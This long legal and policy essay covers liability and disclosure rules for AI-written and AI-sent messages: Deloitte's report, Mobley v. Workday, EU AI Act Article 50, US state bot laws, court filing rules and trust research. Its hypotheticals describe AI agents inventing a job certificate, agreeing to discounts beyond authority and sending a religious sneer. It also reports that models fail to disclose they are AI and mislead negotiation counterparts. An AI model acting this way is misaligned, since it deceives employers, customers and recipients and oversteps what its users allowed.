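Management consultants have no equivalent of the Model Rules, so what they must tell a client depends largely on the contract. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm wrote the government a report, for about A$440,000, on the computer system used to enforce welfare recipients' obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited nonexistent academic works and attributed an invented quotation to a court judgment. That October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

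The main concern was that the client department had received work with invented sources, and that the original report had not mentioned AI. Leaked information was less of a concern because, according to the corrected report, the model ran in the department's own cloud account. Telling the department about the AI in advance would have let it ask for extra checks, but would not have excused the errors.

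A law firm that did the same could have faced professional discipline even if its client was satisfied, whereas Deloitte returned part of its fee. The consultant is in much the same position as Deloitte when she writes her own reports, because she has no licence to lose. A client who wants to know whether AI wrote a report should make disclosure a term of the contract.

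## Who answers when AI agents deal with employers?

A job applicant answers for what her AI agent tells an employer, even if she never read it. Once she has the job, her employer will usually answer to customers for what her AI agent sends them in the course of her work, and can discipline her for it. An employer that screens applicants with software is liable if the screening unlawfully discriminates, and a federal judge in California has held that the software's supplier can be liable too.

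### A certificate the applicant never earned

The consultant once took a course to prepare for a project management certificate but never sat the exam. Her AI agent finds the course receipt in her mailbox, tells the prospective employer that she is a certified project manager, and repeats the claim on the application form. The form ends with a declaration that every answer is true and that a false one is grounds for dismissal. She skims the form, signs it and gets the job. Eight months later, a client asks for proof of the certificate.

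By signing, she adopted every answer as her own, whoever wrote it. Some forms add "to the best of my knowledge", which helps an applicant who misremembered a date but does little for one who did not read her answers. If the AI agent had ticked the box itself, she would have only a weak argument that she had certified nothing, because she gave the software the job of applying.

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, so it doesn't need the declaration to dismiss her. Even if she has a fixed-term contract, general contract law usually lets a party cancel an agreement that it made because of an important false statement, even an honest one. Her ignorance is therefore unlikely to save her job if the employer hired her partly because of the certificate.

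Not knowing that the claim was false helps her more if the employer wants damages. Fraud requires that she knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, although signing without reading could count as reckless. The employer would also have to show a loss. It might have one if a client cancelled a contract that required a certified manager, but not if she did the work well and no client left.

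The declaration can also affect a later lawsuit. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that an employer cannot defeat a discrimination claim with misconduct it discovered only after the dismissal. But if the employer would have dismissed the employee for that misconduct alone, she normally cannot get her job back, and her compensation for lost pay stops on the day of the discovery. A signed warning that false answers lead to dismissal would be good evidence that the employer would have dismissed her.

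Her position gets much worse if she noticed the false claim in her sent mail in the second week and kept quiet, because from then on she was knowingly letting the employer rely on it. She should have corrected it immediately, even at the risk of losing the offer.

### What employers allow

Employers disagree about how much AI help applicants may use. In 2025 the design software company Canva told engineering candidates that it expected them to use AI in technical interviews. Anthropic's guidance that year let applicants refine their written answers with AI but barred it from live interviews unless the company had said otherwise. If the consultant leaves blank the box about AI use on her own application form, she makes a false statement even if the rest of the form is true.

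If an employer has no rule against it, AI help with wording is hard to distinguish from help from a friend or a paid CV writer. An interview is different because the employer wants to find out what the applicant knows and how she thinks. An AI agent that takes a chat interview in her place deceives the employer about who is answering, even if every answer is accurate.

The employer may also be using AI in place of a person. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, reports that about 63% of US applicants have had an interview with an AI system and that 38% have walked away from a job because of one. An employer that automates its side of hiring has little standing to complain that applicants are impersonal, but it still needs to know whose ability it is testing.

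### Too many applications to read

Automated applications also make it harder for applicants to check what they have certified. Daniel Chait, the head of the hiring software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that a job seeker can buy a tool for about $20 that applies to every job on Greenhouse's platform, where an average posting attracts around 254 applicants. Walker cites figures from Ashby, another recruiting company, showing roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. Fortune (2025) reports that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, to an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025.

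AI only partly explains the increase in applications. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) also reports that US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August and that hiring was close to a ten-year low. People apply for more jobs when jobs are scarce. Most of the application figures come from companies that sell hiring services, and they measure different things, so they show a large increase but not its exact size.

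Burleigh reports that job seekers sent an average of 45 applications each in May 2025, up from a monthly average of 22 in 2024. At ten minutes each, checking 45 applications takes seven and a half hours, and checking 500 would take over 80. An applicant who lets a $20 tool send 500 will probably read almost none of them. She makes the same declaration on every form, and a single mistake in her stored profile could reach all 500 employers.

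### When an employee's AI agent writes to a customer

The consultant admits the error about the certificate, and her new employer keeps her on. The company has approved one AI product for email, but she connects her own AI agent to her work mailbox because she prefers it. A customer asks for a 15% discount and delivery a week early, and the AI agent agrees to both.

If someone in her position would normally have the power to agree, the company is bound through apparent authority. A ban on her software makes no difference if the customer has never heard of the ban. The company has a better defence if the customer knew that a senior manager had to approve every discount.

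A US employer is generally liable for harm caused by wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs. Doing the job by a forbidden method does not usually take it outside that scope. If the AI agent told the customer that a competitor was about to go bankrupt, the competitor could sue the company, but it would have to show that the consultant or the company itself was at fault. If the AI agent had used the work mailbox to pursue the consultant's old freelance invoice, the company would probably not be liable, because the invoice had nothing to do with her job.

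If a consultant's AI agent answers a colleague's complaint with a sneer about his religion, that one message will rarely amount to unlawful harassment under US federal law. If the messages continue and the consultant is not the colleague's supervisor, the company is liable if it knew or should have known about them and failed to act. Britain's Equality Act is stricter, making an employer liable for what employees do in the course of their work, even if it didn't know about it, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A ban on unapproved AI tools would help with that defence only if the employer had enforced the ban and trained its staff.

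Once the company has dealt with the customer, it can discipline or dismiss the consultant for breaking its rule. It could also claim its loss from her, though few employees could pay for a large one. Her defence is stronger if her manager knew about the AI agent and praised her for replying quickly. It is stronger still if the company itself supplied the software and switched off the approval step.

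### Grievances and tribunal claims

Employees also use AI to complain about their employers. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that nearly three quarters of European business leaders say AI-assisted complaints, grievances or legal claims have increased. Actuarial Post's *1 in 3 employers link AI to rising workplace disputes* gives a lower figure for the United Kingdom, 33%, from a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher. The headline overstates the finding, because the 33% is a share of employers who had seen more disputes over bullying, harassment or discrimination, not of all employers. Both surveys record employers' impressions, and an employer often cannot tell whether a worker used AI.

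Tribunal statistics show that claims are rising but not why. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that the backlog of individual claims grew by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March, and that judges warned AI was adding to the volume and complexity of submissions. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that the backlog had reached about 70,000 by the end of June, and that the judges called the evidence of AI's effect on complexity anecdotal. A backlog can also grow because tribunals work more slowly.

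Employers complain mainly about the cost of replying. An AI model can turn a short complaint about a rota into ten pages of legal allegations, and an employer that ignores one of them may regret it later. In *The democratisation of employment law and what it means for higher education*, Love, Jackson and Russell (2026) argue that AI is making grievances easier to lodge just as the UK's Employment Rights Act makes employers' mistakes more expensive.

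Workers have good reason to use AI in disputes with employers. An employer usually has a personnel department and a lawyer, while a worker without a union may have neither. In UK employment tribunals each side normally pays its own costs, so a lawyer can cost more than a small claim is worth. In The Irish Times' *AI tools make it 'quicker and easier' to submit worker grievance claims* (2026), an employment law expert said that tools such as ChatGPT make Ireland's complaints process "more accessible" and could be contributing to a rise in complaints. Some of the extra complaints will be well founded, from people who would otherwise have put up with unpaid wages because they didn't know how to claim them.

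A worker is responsible for the facts in her grievance, whoever wrote it. US law generally protects an employee from retaliation if she reports what she reasonably believes to be discrimination, even if she is wrong. That protects a worker whose AI model put the wrong legal label on a real incident, but not one whose AI agent invented an incident, since she cannot have believed an accusation she never read. A sensible employer would meet the worker and ask her to describe what happened in her own words. This would also narrow ten pages of allegations to the few that matter to her.

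### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software concerns Workday, whose products many large employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and that every employer turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

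Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed his first complaint, but her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed much of the second to go ahead. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. She held that a supplier can be such an agent, whether it uses people or software, if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

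She also said that a supplier is not the employer's agent if its software takes no part in the decision. This excludes the supplier of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birth date and discard everyone over 40, and the email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's software, by contrast, allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others.

Judge Lin was worried about a gap in the law. She asked Workday's lawyer what would happen if a supplier's tool rejected graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter, so without Judge Lin's reading of "agent" nobody would be liable.

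In Judge Lin's ruling, the agent is Workday itself, not its software. The ruling still departs from the usual requirement that a principal have the right to control its agent. One of her reasons for holding Workday separately answerable was that its customers allegedly did not tightly control its tools.

She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of *disparate impact*, where a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. Her evidence for an impact at that stage was thin. If 100 people apply for each job and all have an equal chance, someone who makes 100 applications has a 37% chance of getting no offer. At Ashby's 291 applications per hire, the chance is 71%. Mobley's stronger point is his allegation that he never got past the first screening, which far more applicants pass than receive an offer.

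In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of a group. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. The standard was low, and the only immediate effect was that applicants would receive notice and could join. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone. Judge Lin replied that its software scores how well an applicant's skills match a job, and that taking part in a decision covers more than automatic rejection. That reasoning is relevant to other suppliers such as LinkedIn, whose chief executive stresses that its AI Hiring Assistant never rejects anyone automatically, according to Burleigh.

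Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Lin later extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, and in December 2025 approved a plan for notifying people. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law by applicants from other states, because Workday allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she also kept a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

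More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is a serious argument about causation, but it cannot settle the question because it relies on the plaintiffs' own accounts. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

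### Suppliers of AI agents for applicants

Mobley had also argued that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Lin rejected this because Workday did not find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. Under the federal laws on race, sex and disability discrimination, an employment agency also includes anyone who regularly undertakes "to procure for employees opportunities to work for an employer", paid or not. The supplier of a tool that searches for openings and applies to them is much closer to this definition than Workday was. If the tool steered women towards lower-paid jobs, the supplier could face a claim for failing to refer them to better ones. Older applicants would have a weaker claim, because the federal age law covers only agencies that find workers for employers.

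The 2024 ruling gives employers no similar claim over the consultant's invented certificate. The "agent" in that ruling acts for the employer, and the statutes protect applicants from discrimination, not employers from false applications. Her employer would have to show negligence or misrepresentation under state law. The distinction between Workday and an email provider might still influence a court. A tool that only uploads her form is like the email provider, but an AI agent that turns a course receipt into a certificate has helped create the false statement.

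### What each side owes the other

The two sides' duties are most alike for false statements. If the employer's AI interviewer promised the consultant that she could work from home, and she gave up other work because of it, the employer would answer for that promise much as she answers for the certificate.

In other respects, employers and applicants have different duties. An employer must not discriminate, even through software it bought from someone else. An applicant has no comparable duty to the employer and may refuse to apply to a company for any reason. This difference is justified because a biased filter can exclude thousands of people from work, while a false application usually affects a single job.

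Other differences are harder to defend. Employers can make applicants sign a declaration that their application is true, but applicants can rarely make an employer sign a declaration that the job exists. Walker cites Greenhouse data suggesting that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs they post. In most places employers risk little by posting such jobs, although since January 2026 Ontario has required those with 25 or more staff to state whether a posting is for an existing vacancy.

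Proof is also much easier for the employer. It can expose a false certificate with one email to the issuer. An applicant who suspects a biased filter needs data on thousands of other applicants, which the employer or its supplier holds. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained in *Mobley* does not include applicants' ages, and that their expert therefore did not analyse the effect of age.

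## When must the recipient be told that AI wrote or sent a message?

In the European Union, a company that sells an AI agent must usually design it to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The United States has no such general federal rule, and the state laws of California, Utah and Maine do not cover an ordinary email between businesses. Some courts ask lawyers whether they used AI. Florida's trial courts stopped asking in 2026 and now require filers to vouch only that the authorities they cite are real.

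### Four things to disclose

Suppose the consultant's second client is a company in Dublin, and her AI agent emails the company's project manager from her address to say the next report will be ten days late. He might want to know whether AI helped with the wording, whether a person read the email before it was sent, whether a machine will answer his reply, and who it acts for.

Suppose a client receives an email in his consultant's name that gives a new date for their project. If she read the email and meant it, it hardly matters to him whether AI helped with the wording. If nobody read it, he should probably ring her before he moves his own deadlines. If a machine will answer his reply, he may not want to mention that his board is thinking of cancelling the project, though he might tell a consultant he has known for years. He also needs to know whom the machine acts for so that he can hold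 someone to the new date.

The sender's address gives the recipient some information about who or what sent a message. An email from the consultant's address shows who is behind it, but not that AI wrote or sent it. An email from an AI agent's own address, like those OpenAI plans for its dots, may show that AI was involved but leave the recipient unsure whose agent it is. Most existing disclosure rules cover only whether the recipient is talking to a machine.

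### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires *providers* to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. The provider is the company that releases the system under its own name, usually the developer.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an email needs no label if a person uses AI to help write it and then sends it herself, because the recipient is not interacting directly with the AI. The person must have "properly reviewed and sent" the text, so the mere possibility of human review does not remove the duty. The consultant's reviewed drafts therefore need no label, but messages that her AI agent sends unprompted or on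 a standing instruction do. A draft that she approves without reading probably needs a label too, but the developer can see only that she clicked "approve", not whether she read it.

The Commission goes further for AI agents, which must disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Developers often cannot predict whom their agents will write to, so they should build each agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person. It could do this with an AI label at the top of an email, for example. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a hidden watermark or a vague word such as "assistant", so "sent by my assistant" would not be enough either. One clear notice before the first exchange is usually sufficient, though riskier settings such as legal assistance and complaints handling will probably need reminders. An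 agent must always disclose that it is AI if someone asks.

The requirement to name the person behind the AI agent is useful but open to legal challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators did not enact.

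Article 50(1) has two exceptions. One is for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, although a police chatbot that takes reports from the public must still identify itself. The other applies when it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that she is dealing with AI. The Commission would limit this to cases that leave "almost no doubt", such as a coding assistant available only to professional programmers. An email signed with the consultant's name instead suggests that the consultant wrote it.

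Two other parts of Article 50 concern AI-written text, but neither is likely to help the project manager. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, which he would need software to detect. Article 50(4) requires professional users to label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Private correspondence does not count as published, even when it is about work.

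Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed only some of the duties, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, and that extension has now expired. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The EU's AI Office supervises AI agents that run on their developer's own model, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The project manager can complain to them, but a fine would not compensate him for a missed deadline.

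### California, Utah and Maine

In 2019 California became the first US state to require disclosure of some bots. The state's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California, but only if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also do so to deceive the person about the content of the message and thereby encourage a sale or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

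California's bot law sets no fine of its own. According to Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots*, it also gives private individuals no right to sue, although regulators and claimants may try to use the state's unfair competition law. Under that law, public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation.

A 2025 bill would have made the rule much broader. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025), bots would have had to identify themselves before any interaction, answer truthfully when asked, and never pose as human. The last action recorded in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) is from that August, when a committee held the bill back.

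The state instead passed a narrower law, AB 1609, in September 2026. It requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and to offer a way to reach a person, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) explains. Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $10,000, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a business that uses generative AI to deal with someone in a consumer transaction generally must disclose the AI only if that person clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are talking to a human. People in licensed occupations have a stricter duty to disclose the AI prominently, before a written exchange begins, if the AI collects sensitive data or gives advice that someone might base a major decision on. The statute lists legal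 advice as an example, but this duty covers only occupations that Utah's Department of Commerce regulates. Lawyers apparently fall outside it because the state's supreme court regulates them.

Utah's consumer protection agency can fine a business up to $2,500 per violation. A business is safe from enforcement if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation. The same chapter of Utah law bars a business from arguing in its defense in a consumer protection case that the AI made the unlawful statement, much as California's AB 316 does for civil cases generally.

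The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits anyone in trade or commerce from using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking she is dealing with a human, unless she is clearly and conspicuously notified that she is not. The rule applies even if the business doesn't intend to mislead her and she doesn't ask whether she is dealing with a human. A violation is an unfair trade practice, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 if it was intentional.

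The three states would treat the same email differently. Suppose a plumber's AI agent emails a homeowner a quote and signs it with the plumber's name. In Maine, the plumber must tell her that no human is writing. In Utah, he can wait until she asks. In California, he probably breaks the bot law only if he conceals that an AI wrote the email in order to deceive her about the quote, and perhaps not even then, because the law may not cover email.

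### An email from the user's own address

If the consultant's AI agent is a product on sale in the EU, its email to Dublin should have a label at the top that identifies the agent as AI and names her. If the label is missing, the authorities can fine the developer but not the consultant. Freelance work counts as professional use under the Act, but Article 50(1) puts no duty on professional users. She could tell the agent to leave out the label, or delete it herself, without breaching that provision. A developer that let her do so would be taking a risk, because the Commission holds developers responsible for keeping people informed after a product's release.

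The label is required even when someone has an AI agent write to their sister, because the Act's exemption for personal use covers the user's duties but not the developer's. It is not required when an email to a client is handled by the client's own AI agent and no person is meant to see it.

A developer that sells its product only in the United States may fall outside these rules. The Commission accepts that incidental or unforeseeable use of an AI system's output in the EU does not by itself bring a foreign developer under them. But a company that sells software for writing business email can easily foresee that some of that email will go to people in the EU.

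If the client were in San Francisco instead, the consultant could probably send the same email without a label. California defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or substantially all automated, according to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), and the consultant still writes some of her own email. In the text that CalMatters reproduces, the law also defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, and a private email arguably doesn't appear on one. Telling a client that a report is late is also not an attempt to sell anything. The Utah and Maine laws protect consumers, so they are unlikely to help a company that has hired a consultant.

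Ordinary law still protects a recipient who asks whether a person wrote the message. If the project manager writes "is this really you?" and the AI agent answers "yes", he may have a claim for misrepresentation if he relied on that answer and lost money. Silence is much harder to sue over, because US law generally does not impose liability for it unless there was a duty to speak. A recipient who wants to know is therefore better off asking, although most people will not think to question an email from a familiar address.

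No law described here requires anyone to disclose that nobody read a message before it was sent. The European rules come closest, because an unlabelled email should mean that a person properly reviewed it. But recipients can draw that conclusion only if they know the rule and trust the developer to follow it.

### Chatbots on law firms' websites

Lawyers must also follow Rule 7.1 of the professional rules, which prohibits false or misleading communications about a lawyer or the lawyer's services. According to the Oregon State Bar, the Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 (January 2024) and the New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5 (August 2024) both concluded that a chatbot that does not identify itself could break this rule. Without that disclosure, someone who describes her case on a firm's website may believe that a lawyer is assessing it.

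Both opinions are advisory, but a lawyer who breaks the rule itself can face discipline. The duty is wider than the state statutes in one respect, because it protects companies looking for a lawyer as well as consumers. Neither has to ask to be told. Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) quotes the Florida opinion as applying advertising restrictions to chatbots that communicate with "clients or third parties".

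It is narrower in another respect, because it covers only what a lawyer communicates about himself and his services. An AI agent that emails the opposing lawyer to move a meeting is not advertising the lawyer's services. If the agent claimed to be the lawyer, the general ban on dishonesty would be the more natural basis for a complaint. Other rules determine what the lawyer must tell his own client about AI.

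### Court filings

Some judges responded to fake citations in court by requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that several of Florida's circuit courts, which conduct trials, had recently ordered filers to disclose AI use and certify that their citations were accurate. The details varied by circuit.

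The Florida Supreme Court replaced these orders on 28 May 2026 with *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case number SC2026-0673. Under the amended rule, everyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. According to the ABA Journal, sanctions can include a reprimand, payment of the other side's legal fees and dismissal of the case.

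A separate Florida Supreme Court order overrode the circuits' own requirements, as Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2026) explains. In response, the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit withdrew its AI order on 1 June through *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026). Circuit-wide orders therefore no longer require filers in Florida state courts to disclose AI use. The change does not bind federal judges or other states, so lawyers elsewhere must still check each court's requirements. Courts can also order disclosure as a penalty. For example, the Ninth Circuit required two immigration lawyers to disclose any use of AI for two years.

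Florida's certificate has some advantages over a disclosure rule. It covers fake cases copied from an old brief as well as those that came straight from a chatbot. It also avoids the question of what counts as using AI, which is hard to answer now that legal databases and word processors include it. And it is easier to check. The immigration lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case thought their firm had banned AI, so they might have sincerely but wrongly certified that they had not used it. If they had certified that their two invented cases existed, anyone with a legal database could have shown that this was false.

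Disclosure can help a judge or an opponent decide which filings to check first, but this benefit shrinks as AI becomes more common. A clerk with little time knows where to start when one brief in ten carries a notice, but the notice hardly narrows the search when nine in ten do.

A lawyer who doesn't check a draft before filing it will probably sign the certificate anyway. The phrase "accurately cited" is also ambiguous. It clearly covers a case's name and reference, and probably any quotation from it, but courts will have to decide whether it covers a real case that does not support the argument. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "surreal" to see the requirement in writing, because lawyers should obviously cite only real authorities. This criticism is largely fair, because a lawyer's signature already implied that the authorities were real. The certificate mainly adds a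 single statewide standard and an express power to punish people who ignore it.

### Witness statements in England and Wales

In an interim report published on 17 February 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed different rules for written arguments and trial witness statements. The group, led by the senior judge Colin Birss, proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in written arguments, as long as the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. For trial witness statements, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare them, according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*.

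The difference exists because a judge can check a legal argument against the cases it cites, but has no such source for a witness's memory. A statement should be in the witness's own words as far as practicable, because the judge uses those words to decide how certain and how reliable the witness is. If the consultant's dispute over the late work reached an English court, she might tell her lawyer, "I think I warned them in March." An AI model asked to tidy this up might write, "I informed the company in March." That makes a hesitant memory sound firm, even though no fact has been invented. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports that some of those who responded to the council feared that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence".

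A human lawyer can do the same damage, and lawyers have always polished the witness statements they draft. This weakens the case for a special rule about AI, but a lawyer knows that he should not polish a statement and can answer questions about what the witness first told him.

According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI* (2026), the Civil Justice Council's general principle was to require a declaration when AI has generated evidence on which the court is to rely, but not for other uses such as administrative tasks. The council's consultation questions in *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) also offered respondents the alternative of a specific declaration that the lawyer had used AI.

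After the consultation closed in April, the working group confirmed that existing professional duties were sufficient for written arguments. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* reports that the group is still exploring what it calls "proportionate transparency" for trial witness statements, and that the Court of Appeal has recommended a similar inquiry for criminal cases. The softer phrase "proportionate transparency" suggests that the group may not require an unqualified declaration that nobody used AI.

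None of this is a rule yet. In mid-November the Civil Justice Council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim report. The group's remit covers only lawyers, so its recommendations may not apply to a self-represented litigant who has a chatbot write her statement.

### Should senders have to disclose AI?

The best argument for disclosure is that the recipient has to make decisions that depend on who is writing to him. The project manager in Dublin has to decide how much to confide, how far to rely on the new date, and whether to ring the consultant. She knows whether a machine is answering her email and can tell him in one line. If she doesn't, he may tell a machine something he meant only for her.

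Disclosure also makes errors easier to catch. If the AI agent made up a date, the client could find out with a five-minute phone call before planning around it. But he is unlikely to question an email that appears to come from the person who would know the date.

However, a label can stigmatise help that harms nobody. Suppose the consultant is dyslexic and uses AI to correct emails that she writes and checks herself. A label on each one could make clients think she is careless or delegates her work to a machine, although her emails contain fewer mistakes than before. Nobody expects her to disclose a spellchecker or a colleague who reads her drafts. Experiments can measure how much readers actually mark down labelled work.

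Labels can also become so routine that nobody reads them. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" in its guidelines and wants notices to be proportionate. People who intend to deceive will leave the label out, and recipients used to labels may then trust an unlabelled message too much. Labels are also easy to fake, so recipients may eventually need digitally signed proof of whom an AI agent acts for.

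More seriously, a label can shift the risk of an error onto the recipient. OpenAI's warnings to users helped it defeat a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. If the consultant's $22,000 acceptance had ended with "sent by my AI assistant", a court might have expected the company to check before relying on it. A user could therefore label every message mainly to protect herself, and take less care over their contents. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that disclosure does not reduce the sender's responsibility for accuracy.

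Most of these objections apply to disclosing AI help with a draft. If the consultant has read an email and takes responsibility for it, she should not have to explain how she wrote it. The exceptions are cases where the wording is evidence about the person, such as a witness statement or a live job interview.

The objections are much weaker when nobody has read the message or when a machine will answer the reply. The recipient would reasonably have assumed that a person was reading at the other end, and there is no careful author for a label to stigmatise. A useful notice would be specific, for example "An AI agent sent this for me and I have not read it. Please call me before relying on the date." If the consultant is reluctant to send a client such a notice, that suggests the client would want to know.

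Such notices could also become routine if most business email is eventually sent without a person reading it first. Marking the messages that a person did read would then make more sense, although senders would have an obvious reason to lie.

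## How do disclosure and delegation change people's behaviour?

In experiments, people who admit to using AI lose some of their readers' trust, and people who hand a task to a machine are more likely to cheat at it. AI models don't reliably disclose that they are AI when asked, and they often mislead the other side in a negotiation. A user therefore has reasons not to mention her use of AI and to keep her instructions vague, and rules about disclosure and intent have to take those reasons into account.

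### What an honest label costs

Suppose the consultant ends her email to the project manager in Dublin with "I used AI to help write this." Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied how people react to such admissions in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that trust fell in every experiment. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

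Trust still fell when the sender softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a person had reviewed it. This is a problem for the consultant, because "I checked this myself" is the most useful thing she can tell a client. Participants who used AI often reacted in much the same way. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), an essay on the study by the two researchers, explains that people still expect human effort in writing, so work seems less legitimate when the writer draws attention to the machine.

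Other researchers have found similar effects. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a 2022 paper in which readers believed news less if they knew that AI had written it. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins tested messages on 547 people and found an "AI penalty" both for text that AI had written entirely and for text it had only helped write.

Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 professionals about their impressions of a congratulatory work email and the manager who had sent it. According to CORDIS's *Should AI write your work emails?*, 83% thought the manager was sincere if AI had helped only a little, but only 40% to 52% did if it had helped a lot. Participants generally found the AI-assisted messages polished and professional, but thought less of the sender.

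A congratulatory note is close to the worst case for AI because its value depends on sincerity, whereas a client told that a report will be ten days late mainly needs the date to be right. These studies also measured ratings, so a 20% fall in rated trust does not mean that a fifth of clients would leave. Someone who has worked with the consultant for two years has better evidence of her reliability than an AI disclosure at the bottom of an email.

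### Why few people will volunteer it

Schilke and Reimann also tested what happens when someone else reveals a person's use of AI, for example after running the text through an AI detector. Trust fell further than when people disclosed it themselves, so anyone who expects to be found out is better off disclosing it first.

Most people who have an AI agent write in their name have little reason to expect exposure. Suppose disclosing the agent's role would lower a client's trust in a consultant by 20%, and exposure would lower it by 40%, a figure invented for the example. Staying silent then preserves more trust on average unless her chance of exposure is above one in two. That chance is probably far lower for an ordinary email from her own address.

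If disclosure is voluntary, it will probably be rare, and people who disclose will lose business to competitors who keep quiet. A compulsory rule removes that disadvantage only if somebody enforces it. The University of Arizona researchers suggest that the threat of exposure could make people comply if an organisation enforced its policy strictly, with tools such as AI detectors. But detectors sometimes flag text that a person wrote, so the heaviest penalty could fall on somebody who had done nothing wrong. The EU makes developers build the notice into the product, so disclosure doesn't depend on the person with the most to lose from it.

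Lower trust is sometimes justified, though, since the project manager should trust an email less if nobody read it before it went out. The penalty may also shrink as AI becomes ordinary in office work, but the researchers do not know whether it will last.

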